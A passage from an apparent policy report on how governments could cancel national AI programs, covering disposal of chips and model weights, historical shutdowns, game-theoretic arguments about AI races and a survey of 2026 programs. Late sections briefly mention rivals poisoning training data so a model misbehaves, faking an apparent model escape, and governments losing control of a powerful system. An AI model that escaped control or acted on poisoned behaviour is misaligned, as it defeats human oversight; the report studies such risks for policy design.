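Congress could keep the political choice in elected hands by setting the acceptable level of risk in the statute. The board would decide only whether the evidence showed that the program had exceeded that level, and a finding that it had would start a pause. If the president and Congress wanted to continue, they could pass a law to lift the pause and explain why. Congress can move quickly when alarmed, as it did in declaring war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. A pause would still sometimes hold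 up a safe program that an elected president wanted, perhaps for months, if Congress disagreed or failed to act.

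## What happens to chips, model weights and sites after cancellation?

After a government cancels an AI program, it still has data centers, chips and at least one set of model weights. If it leaves them all in working order, a later government can restart the program cheaply, much as NASA built the Space Launch System from Constellation's hardware. But if the assets have no other planned use, the program's defenders can argue that stopping would waste them.

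Suppose a cancelled program has spent $30 billion on hardware and $10 billion on training a model. A successor that inherits both needs money only for staff and power. If the government has sold the hardware, replacing it could cost up to $30 billion. If the government has also destroyed every copy of the weights, the total could reach $40 billion.

### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was supposed to be the world's largest particle accelerator, in a ring-shaped tunnel south of Dallas. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), given as testimony to Congress, predicted that continued funding would become more likely as construction advanced, even if costs rose. Congress cancelled the project 18 months later. The Energy Department had estimated its cost at $8.25 billion in 1991, but in June 1993 GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put it at more than $11 billion. Management problems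 and the federal deficit also turned Congress against the project. It had cost about $2 billion by the time it was cancelled, some of it paid by Texas.

When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, nobody had a firm estimate of what closing it would cost. Officials guessed $1.1 billion over five years, including a settlement with Texas. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) reports that the estimate without the settlement was $695 million in February 1994 and $568 million in March. Congress had provided $640 million for closing, and the Department of Energy had another $95 million left over, so it could end contracts quickly. By February it had terminated all but two of the 1,278 subcontracts it considered. The remaining two were cheaper to finish. The larger one needed another $544,000 of work, while ending it would have cost about $632,000.

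The project left about 15 miles of tunnels and shafts. One contractor had planned to refill the tunnel, but technical consultants said it would be better and cheaper to let it fill with water. Cheaper methods cut the estimate for restoring the site from $110 million to $25 million.

The laboratories and equipment caused more trouble because people could still use them. Congress asked for a plan for these assets only when it cancelled the project. Texas advisers considered about 60 ideas and recommended studying three: a superconductivity center, a computing center and a cancer treatment facility.

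None of these plans could go ahead until the lawyers had settled who owned the property. Under a 1990 agreement, Texas would get its money back if the collider was cancelled. The state claimed $539 million, and GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994) found that the Energy Department agreed Texas had invested about $500 million. But disposal stopped while the two sides negotiated a settlement, and the department's chief scientist in Dallas told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that they were waiting on the lawyers.

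The department also asked for another $180 million, partly to pay for new uses of the assets. Congress refused, but according to GAO (1994), negotiators from both chambers let the department spend $65 million of the closing money on finishing partly built facilities. Closing money can easily go to more construction if the law doesn't limit its use.

The collider never restarted. An investor bought the site in 2006 to turn it into a data center, but he died that year, and a chemical company bought the site in 2012. The United States agreed in 1997 to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, a European accelerator, and American physicists moved much of their work there.

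### Biological weapons

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the US stockpile included 220 pounds of anthrax. The Army destroyed its main stocks at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, under a disposal plan that cost about $12 million and ended in 1972. The declassified papers in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show that the Defense Department also planned to cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million.

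Several agencies wanted the buildings. The 1970 *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* records that the health secretary had asked for the main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The Army and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended keeping Fort Detrick at half capacity, which would have made a restart much easier. Guhin suggested announcing that the Pine Bluff plant would not be "mothballed for future programs". Fort Detrick's conversion to a cancer research center was announced on October 18, 1971 (Nixon Library, 2023), and Pine Bluff's plant became a toxicology laboratory. Giving the buildings to scientists doing other work made it harder for the Army to take them back.

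The destruction was less complete than it seemed. Testimony to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, describes a January 1970 order for a full inventory at six Fort Detrick laboratories. But after Nixon's order the CIA kept a stock in one of its own buildings, including 100 grams of anthrax as well as the shellfish toxin. The former head of the CIA's chemistry branch told the committee he had never heard of an order from the agency's leaders to destroy it. An inventory of an AI program would have to cover every agency and contractor that had received a copy of the model, including those outside the program.

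Nixon also allowed defensive research, including work on offensive uses if it was necessary for defense. Wampler writes that this overlap helped persuade the Soviet Union that the Americans had never really stopped. The exception also left dangerous material in use. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick had sent them, though he died before trial. Keeping a dangerous model for safety research would create similar risks.

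### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. The program cost about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, and produced six complete devices and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk decided to end it soon after taking office in 1989.

South African engineers removed the highly enriched uranium from the country's nuclear weapons, melted it down and returned it to the state nuclear agency by early 1991. An outside physicist audited this step. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the program for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the rest of the work as haphazard in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). The weapons stayed in storage without their uranium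 until 1993, in case the government changed its mind. Engineers then cut up the gun barrels that would have fired one piece of uranium into another, but they stored some of the other parts instead of destroying them.

South Africa said it had destroyed all the weapons components, including drawings and computer software, according to Nonproarchive's *South Africa* (2023). But Kelley writes that the engineers paid little or no attention to computers and their codes, which is where carelessness would be most harmful in an AI program.

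South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but the treaty did not oblige it to disclose past weapons work. IAEA inspectors soon suspected a weapons program because the country had declared so much weapon-grade uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. De Klerk admitted the program's existence in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to check that it was over.

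Teams of about 12 people made three main visits that year and compared the uranium South Africa declared with the amount its plants could have produced. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* explains that an earlier check had found "apparent discrepancies", but the figures for highly enriched uranium became consistent once inspectors counted the material used in weapons. A video from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Rendering Useless of South African Test Shafts by ARMSCOR* (1993) shows that inspectors also had two underground test shafts filled with sand, scrap metal and cement. The IAEA revisited the main sites in 2004, and in 2010 it reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in the country.

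The IAEA kept poor records of its own work. By 2004 it could find almost none of the detailed records from the 1993 visits, and in 2009 a clerk destroyed some rediscovered files. According to South African History Online, South Africa had also left gaps in the history by destroying about 12,000 documents, reportedly to stop a later government from rebuilding the weapons. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* reports that, of South Africa's three secret weapons programs, only the nuclear program had its end verified internationally.

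### Chips, data centers and power

An AI program's chips would be much easier to reuse than a collider tunnel. The processors that train a language model can also help forecast the weather, simulate new materials or run ordinary software for another agency. This weakens the argument that cancelling the program would waste them, but a new owner could also use them to continue the cancelled work.

Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. In June 2025 Amazon cut the rental price of some servers with Nvidia chips by up to 45 percent. If chips that cost $10 billion lost 30 percent of their value each year, they would be worth $7 billion after one year and $4.9 billion after two. An ownership dispute like the one in Texas could cost $3 billion if it held up the sale for the first year. Storing the chips in case they are needed again is a poor compromise, because they would keep losing value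 and would make an early restart easy.

The best way to dispose of the chips depends on why the government cancelled the program. If the program was too expensive, the government could sell them to the highest bidder. If it was too dangerous, selling them to a private AI laboratory might only move the danger elsewhere. The government could divide the chips among universities and agencies, and remove the fast network connections that let thousands of them work together. This would make large training runs harder but perhaps not impossible, since researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections. Shredding the chips is easier to verify, but the government would lose the money from selling them.

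*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organization RAND, describes six ways to check how countries use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. A government checking its own retired data center has an easier job, because its inspectors can enter the building, read serial numbers and look at the power meter.

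Inspectors could also adapt the uranium accounting used in South Africa. If 10,000 chips ran for 200 days, they provided 2 million chip-days of computing. If the program's declared work used only 1.7 million, inspectors should ask whether the other 300,000 trained an unreported model. But this method wouldn't detect copying of model weights, which takes almost no computing.

Barnett and Scher list two related open questions: which chips would need monitoring after a halt, and how governments could make sure that known chips did not break it. Both also helped write a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would require countries to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. That is a very strict limit, and a government would need it only if it thought that quite small projects were dangerous.

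Power contracts can outlast both the program and its chips. Suppose a program has agreed to buy 500 megawatts at $80 per megawatt-hour for another 12 years, and after cancellation can resell it for only $60. The yearly loss would be:

500 × 8,760 hours × $20 = $87.6 million

Over 12 years this comes to about $1.05 billion, on top of any lease charges. If power prices rose above $80, the government would make a profit instead. The contract should let the government transfer the power to another user without the supplier's consent. Otherwise the cheapest use for the power might be another AI data center on the same site.

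### Four choices for model weights

Model weights are the hardest asset to account for because they can fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes.

| Choice | What inspectors can verify | Who could restart the work | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | That staff wiped or shredded every listed drive | Anyone with a hidden copy, or a team able to retrain the model | Evidence for safety research, investigations and public records |
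| Sealed storage | That the stored copy is intact and nobody has opened it | Whoever can get the keys | Little, if researchers can request access |
| Transfer to another agency | That the agency received the weights, and how it says it uses them | The new agency | Little, though secrecy may keep out other researchers |
| Release | That the published copy is genuine | Anyone with enough computing power | Control over the model, permanently |

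When a cancelled program deletes its model weights, no inspector can prove that nobody made another copy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A sworn statement creates a penalty for lying but doesn't find hidden copies. Deletion would be more convincing if the program had encrypted the weights from the beginning and logged every copy.

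Deletion may also conflict with records law. US agencies generally need the National Archives' approval to destroy federal records, and the legal definition of a record may be broad enough to cover model weights. A contractor suing over its termination, or investigators studying an accident, might also need the model.

Sealed storage preserves this evidence. Inspectors can record a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file, and later check that the stored weights still produce it. The hash would be little help in finding stolen copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. To prevent a quiet restart, the government could split the decryption key among five people and require three of them to open the file. No more than two should answer to the president, so that the president's subordinates could not open it on their own.

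Another agency that receives the weights could use them to test defenses against similar models, but it could also gradually resume the old program. Its permission should list the permitted experiments and ban further training. Publishing the weights allows the widest research and may suit a program cancelled because it was useless, as when Japan gave away its Fifth Generation software. It is the worst choice for a program cancelled because its model was dangerous, since other people can remove the model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

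The government should probably destroy all but one copy of a dangerous model and seal that copy for two or three years while investigators study it. It would then delete the copy unless the legislature voted to keep it. This would lose some research, but it would require officials to justify keeping the model.

### What people remember

Destroying a model's weights leaves the knowledge of how to train it intact. Researchers remember which methods worked, and many records of failed experiments can keep a new team from repeating the same failures. Another model can learn some of the original's abilities by training on its answers, so saved answers need protection too.

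South Africa's engineers had to find new jobs quickly. Kelley reports that in 1993 a former bomb factory was making magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who supplied Iran and Libya, though the evidence is uncertain. Other governments also worried about the spread of weapons expertise. In 1992 the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community agreed to create a center in Moscow to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

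AI researchers would have less trouble finding work, but a rival laboratory might hire a whole team. The government could offer them jobs in safety testing or computer security. It could also keep secrecy rules in force for methods that remain dangerous, though a ban on using anything they know would be unreasonable. The government should return or delete personal and licensed data it no longer has a right to use, and keep a description of what the data contained.

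### A decommissioning plan

US nuclear regulators make reactor owners show that they will have enough money to dismantle their plants. An AI program could have a similar plan before it bought its first chip. It would need at least five parts:

1. An inventory of chips, sites, contracts, datasets and every copy of the weights, including earlier versions saved during training. Each entry should name the owner and whoever holds the asset. The program should update the list at every milestone review, and an outside auditor should check it.
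2. A custodian outside the program, with legal power to take over the sites and weights on the day of cancellation. This body should have no role in AI development, and should keep weights and chips under separate managers.
3. A reserve fund that the program can't spend on its own work. For the Super Collider, the March 1994 estimate of closing costs was more than a quarter of what the project had spent. That share may not suit AI, because chips are easier to sell than a tunnel, so the custodian should estimate the cost afresh each year.
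4. A ban on reuse for the cancelled purpose, which would also bind anyone who bought the chips or took over the sites. It should name permitted uses, such as weather forecasting, and require a new law for any exception.
5. Inspection by a body other than the custodian, soon after closing and then at intervals. A stored model could be running again within days, so inspectors would need to return much more often than the IAEA did in South Africa. They should keep their records in at least two places.

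A plan this detailed would cost money even if the program never closed, and some of it would go out of date. A ban on reuse would also lower the chips' resale price. But having a plan would help a government that wanted to end the program, because the program's defenders could no longer say that nobody knew what to do with the assets. They could still argue against dismantling the assets if rivals were about to build something similar.

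## Does a program that can be cancelled lose credibility against rivals?

Whether a national AI program loses credibility by being cancellable depends on why its rival is racing. The program's defenders could object that no rival will take it seriously while its own government might stop it, and they would have a point about a rival that wants to win whatever anyone else does. But a rival may be racing mainly because it is afraid of losing, and a government that can stop its own program can offer that rival a way out of the race.

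### The objection

The argument has three steps:

1. A program deters a rival only if the rival believes that the government will see it through.
2. A visible exit, such as a sunset clause, suggests that the government may not.
3. The rival will therefore wait for the program to end or press harder, either by speeding up its own work or by trying to get the program cancelled.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument that a side can gain by giving up its freedom to retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to stand and fight, and an enemy that understands this may decide not to attack.

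Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt them, for example with a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the start, as when they mobilize troops. In his model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, but this also created a greater risk of war.

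A finished data center is mostly a sunk cost, and a right to cancel the program doesn't change what the government paid for it. The objection is therefore mainly that a cancellable program ties the government's hands less, because low termination charges and regular renewal votes make it easier to back down. A government could tie its hands with the take-or-pay lease described earlier, under which stopping cost more than finishing, but the lease would be just as hard to leave if the program turned out to be dangerous.

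Large investments don't prove commitment either. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilizing an army both sinks costs, because it takes money, and ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war. In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, leaders sometimes bluff. Building a data center also takes money and improves a program's chance of success, so a rival that sees one going up can't be sure the government will carry on.

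The second step is weaker than it looks because rivals already know that Congress can end any US program, so adding a way to cancel one only changes the odds of cancellation. If the yearly chance of cancellation rose from 1 percent to 5 percent, the program's chance of lasting five years would fall from 95 percent to 77 percent. A rival might notice the difference but could hardly count on the program ending.

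The third step contains two opposite predictions. The rival could slow the race by waiting, which the other country might welcome, or speed it up by pressing harder. The rival's choice depends on why it is racing.

### The offer to stop

Schelling also supplied much of the reply in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he argued that a threat works only when it comes with an assurance. A guard who tells an intruder to stop must also convince him that he will be safe if he does. If China believes that the United States will build AGI whatever China does, it gains no safety by holding back.

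A government that can stop its program can offer to do so if its rival stops too. The offer is more believable if the program passes the three tests of cancellability. A president without the legal power to end the program would be promising something only Congress could deliver. If ending the program were expensive, the rival would doubt that the government would pay the bill. The rival would also worry that the program might return under another name, as Constellation did.

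### When each side is right

A simple game shows when the offer could work. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the state making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

holding back: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

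racing: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

A state does at least as well by holding back when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, that is, when the probability p that the other state also holds back is at least one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which each state prefers restraint only if it expects the same from the other.

Suppose China gives a 30 percent chance that the United States will hold back. Holding back is then worth 1.2 to China and racing 1.6, so it races. If a convincing exit raised that chance to 60 percent, holding back would be worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so China would hold back. The United States has to be equally confident that China will hold back, so an exit on one side may not be enough.

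Suppose racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. The expected payoff from racing becomes 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and China would race even if it were certain that the United States would hold back. An exit would not change China's choice, and the United States would get 0 instead of 1 if it used the exit.

Between these cases, the higher the payoff from racing alone, the more confident each state must be that the other will hold back. If the payoff is 3.5, each must think the probability of this is at least 67 percent. If it is 3.9, the minimum rises to 91 percent.

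Restraint is easier to sustain when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. If each state can see what the other did and race again in the next round, both can benefit from holding back as long as they value the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. This helps little if a state could win the whole race with one short, secret effort.

### NATO's missiles

In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, to counter the Soviet Union's SS-20 missiles. It also offered arms talks, which NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979) describes as an effort "to obviate the need for such deployments". NATO had announced the program and a way out of it on the same day, in what became known as the dual-track decision.

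For the first four years, events fit the objection quite well. The Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s and had a reason to wait, because huge protests in Western Europe might have stopped the American missiles without any Soviet concession. Talks began in November 1981. The next summer the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe, but their governments rejected it. When the West German parliament approved deployment in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out.

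In June 1984, the Dutch government set an exact threshold for opting out of NATO's cruise missile deployment. The Soviet Union then had 378 SS-20s, and the Dutch said they would accept their share of the cruise missiles only if that number had grown by November 1985. The Soviet Union ignored the offer. By the deadline NATO counted 441 SS-20s, so the Dutch agreed to take the missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet, while inspectors from each side monitored the other.

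Historians disagree about why Moscow signed. *NATO's double-track decision*, from ENRS, a European network for the study of 20th-century history, argues that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology. But they eventually did give up the missiles. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and in early 1987 he dropped his demand that a missile treaty wait for limits on American missile defenses. NATO's deployment probably mattered too, because it gave the alliance something to trade. The option to cancel the deployment was also necessary, since NATO could not have traded missiles it was determined to keep.

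It also helped that NATO's missiles would arrive unless the two sides reached a deal, so Moscow could not get rid of them by letting the talks drag on. If the decision had expired in 1983 unless every host country renewed it, Moscow would have had a much better reason to wait. This is an argument against relying on a sunset clause alone for an AI program in a race. The comparison has limits because inspectors can count missiles and watch crews destroy them, while verifying that model weights have been deleted is much harder.

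### The argument over an AI race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a US lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States could not let China get there first. But he also wanted a comfortable lead to leave time for safety work, and he suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Both ideas require a program that can slow down. A country with a 12-month lead and a way to halt its program could stop for six months and still be ahead.

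Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumption that winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing a mistake. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centers before the system was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home. For these reasons, they think racing alone would turn out badly, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

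Two payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table seem to be swapped. With that corrected, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, because they value mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual race at only 1. The numbers are illustrative, and a leader who trusted the country's engineers and doubted that China would attack could choose very different ones. In another case they describe, a self-interested United States would build first if it saw a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build one.

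Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they put more faith in verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would need data centers too large to hide, and that states could keep those sites separate from their military computers, so that inspectors would learn few other secrets. This seems too hopeful for 2026, because satellite images can reveal a data center but can't easily show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing.

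In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect threats to play a larger part in restraining rivals. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power holds back because its rivals could sabotage any project that seemed likely to dominate them. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers such deterrence promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If projects became hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. The paper also doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently.

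A threat of sabotage is less dangerous if the country under threat can comply. If a government could halt its program and prove it had done so, a worried rival would have an alternative to attacking. But the same ability could invite extortion, since a rival that forced one halt with threats might try again.

### What Washington and Beijing say

In September 2026 President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements are nearly identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

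Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

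The two governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Bessent argued that American laboratories have to stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

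The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of US-China talks was due on November 27. Expectations were low. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

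None of the announced agreements would limit the training of models. Trump's remark about winning fits the version of the game in which racing alone scores 5. Xi's words fit a trust dilemma better, but public statements are weak evidence of what either leader believes. A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can still offer to stop its program if the rival also stops. If the rival refuses, the program continues and the government loses little.

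### Exits a rival could exploit

Whether a program continues or stops by default should depend on whether its exit is triggered by a rival's conduct or by a risk finding. If the United States offers to stop when China does, its program should continue until there is good evidence that China has stopped. But if a test suggests that a model is dangerous, training should stop until the program can show otherwise, because an uncontrolled American model would threaten Americans whether or not China was still racing.

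A rival could cheat on a mutual halt by moving its project to a hidden site. The two countries could reduce this risk by stopping in stages and letting either one restart if it found a breach, much as the snapback procedure let any party to the Iran deal bring back sanctions. But a data center that can restart within a week would do little to reassure a nervous rival. The 1987 INF Treaty handled a similar problem by giving both sides three years to destroy their missiles while inspectors watched.

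If a program has a risk trigger, a rival might try to fake or provoke the finding that would set it off. It could tamper with a test, plant a false report, or attack the program's computers so that a model appeared to have escaped. In the earlier test example, about 30 percent of alarms were right. If interference doubled the rate of false alarms from 10 to 20 percent, only about 17 percent would be right, just below the 20 percent at which stopping was worthwhile. A second test that the rival couldn't interfere with would largely solve this, because alarms raised by both tests would be right about 63 percent of the time.

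If foreign agents poisoned the training data so that a model misbehaved, the danger would be real, and the program should stop using that model whoever was to blame. But the theft rule suggested earlier should change, because if a second theft of model weights automatically ended the program, a rival could end it by stealing the weights twice. Each theft should instead lead to a pause until the program has fixed its security, and Congress should decide whether to close it.

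The program's defenders might also blame a rival for a genuine alarm. The certifier should investigate such claims, but training should stay paused in the meantime. Otherwise, accusing China would be enough to cancel any warning.

### Who should know the terms

Exit terms can't reassure a rival if they are secret, and a legislature can't enforce them if it has never seen them. But publishing every detail of the terms would show a rival which tests to corrupt and how much it could do without losing the deal.

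Governments have sometimes made promises to rivals and hidden them from their own public. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy privately promised the Soviet Union that he would remove American missiles from Turkey, and they were gone by the following spring. The promise helped to end the crisis without making him look weak. But Kennedy's officials concealed it for years, and many Americans concluded that firmness alone had worked. A secret deal to stop an AI program would also be fragile, because Congress might fund the program without knowing about the president's promise.

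The law should state publicly what a rival must do to trigger a halt, who certifies a risk finding and what happens next. Fearon's reasoning about tied hands applies to restraint too, since a government that had publicly offered to stop would be embarrassed to refuse once the rival had met the terms. Test questions and monitoring methods should stay secret, but the certifier and cleared members of Congress should have access to them. The rival would still need a way to check a mutual halt, such as a list of the sites involved and permission to inspect them.

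A halt for safety reasons is harder to handle. The government could notify China through the new incident channel, so that China would not mistake the halt for an attempt to hide something, but China would then also know that it had time to catch up. The government might reasonably keep a halt of a few days secret. A rival would probably notice a long one anyway, from the site's power use or from researchers looking for other jobs.

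## How cancellable are the national AI programs running in 2026?

The national AI programs running in late 2026 are much smaller than the AGI megaproject that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed, and most aim to provide models or computing for science and industry. Governments could still stop most of them fairly cheaply, mainly because they have committed little money so far.

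| Question | US Genesis Mission | South Korea's model contest | South Korea's frontier program | EU gigafactories | China's AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What created it? | An executive order | A science ministry project | A science ministry project, due to start in March 2027 | An EU regulation | State Council plans |
| Who pays? | Congress, year by year, with help from companies | The ministry, one stage at a time | The government and private investors | EU and national budgets for up to 35 percent, investors for the rest | Many national and local bodies; the total is unclear |
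| Who reviews it? | The energy secretary reports progress | The ministry's evaluators score each team | Undecided | EuroHPC, the EU body running the tender, accepts each site before paying | Ministries check progress toward targets |
| Does it have an end date? | No | Final selection in February 2027, but support may continue | Undecided | EuroHPC's 2021 mandate runs to the end of 2033 | No, only target dates |
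| Can a risk finding stop it? | The order has no such rule | The announced scoring has no such rule | Undecided | Regulators can restrict a dangerous model, which is not the same | The main plans have no such rule |
| Who could end it tomorrow? | The president could revoke the order | The ministry | The ministry | EuroHPC, before it signs contracts | The national leadership |

The most common ways to keep these programs cancellable are short-term funding and payment in stages. Sunset clauses are rare. The two programs with the clearest published rules are the Genesis Mission and the Korean contest, and neither set of rules includes termination triggers tied to risk or a planned exit.

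### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but gives it a different task. The Energy Department must link its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, then use it to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The order, signed on November 24, 2025, set these deadlines:

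- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges
- 90 days to identify the available computing resources
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models and plan how to add more data
- 240 days to review laboratories where AI could direct robots
- 270 days, or until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge

These deadlines can make the department work faster, but missing one has no consequence under the order.

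The energy secretary must also report to the president every year, starting in November 2026. The report covers the platform's condition, its users, research results, partnerships, and any further powers or support the Mission needs. The order does not require the secretary to assess the Mission's dangers or say whether it should continue, nor to send the report to Congress or publish it.

The Genesis report describes progress, but it can't hold the program back from its next stage as a milestone review can. If the report is late or describes a failure, the work continues unless someone separately decides to end it. The secretary also updates the list of scientific challenges each year, which could end work on one challenge but would leave the platform running.

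The Genesis Mission depends on Congress for most of its plans, since its executive order added no money or legal authority. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) traces some of the early funding to the 2025 budget law, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million through September 2026 for "transformational artificial intelligence models", including self-improving ones.

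In 2026 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to set up several AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected that request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft instead recommended a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis Mission work across three offices. That is less than half a percent of the $100 billion a year that a modern Manhattan Project might cost. Congress had not passed a final bill by late November, so a stopgap law was keeping the Energy Department at its 2026 funding level until December 11.

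Congress has limited the Genesis Mission's growth without stopping it. It would also be hard to calculate how much stopping it would save. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the Energy Department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April that it had been hard to define "exactly how much it is we need".

The Mission is also gaining defenders quickly. In July the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reported that the department's call for proposals had drawn responses from all 50 states. By October the department had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models.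 The agencies' share must come from money that Congress has approved or will approve, so Congress could still shrink it by refusing funds. But each agency now has its own reason to ask for that money. The Mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that it was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not reach its full scale without "Congress making it their own".

A future president could revoke the order in a day, but the national laboratories would keep their supercomputers and staff. They would also keep separate legal powers to do AI research, including the power to run a program that Congress created in a 2021 law. That law authorized money only through 2025, but the power to run the program did not expire. Revoking the order would end the coordination and perhaps the name, but to end the work, the president would also have to direct the department to stop, and Congress would have to stop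 funding it.

The lack of a risk trigger matters most in biology. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that AI combined with automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens, and they note that the government had not finished revising its rules on such research. The order requires cybersecurity and careful vetting of outside users. If a Genesis model turned out to be dangerous anyway, the secretary could use his general powers to halt work on it, but the order would not require him to.

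### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's program has the strongest reviews because losing teams are eliminated. In June 2025, the science ministry launched a contest to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can use. The target was for the model to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams and planned to narrow them to two.

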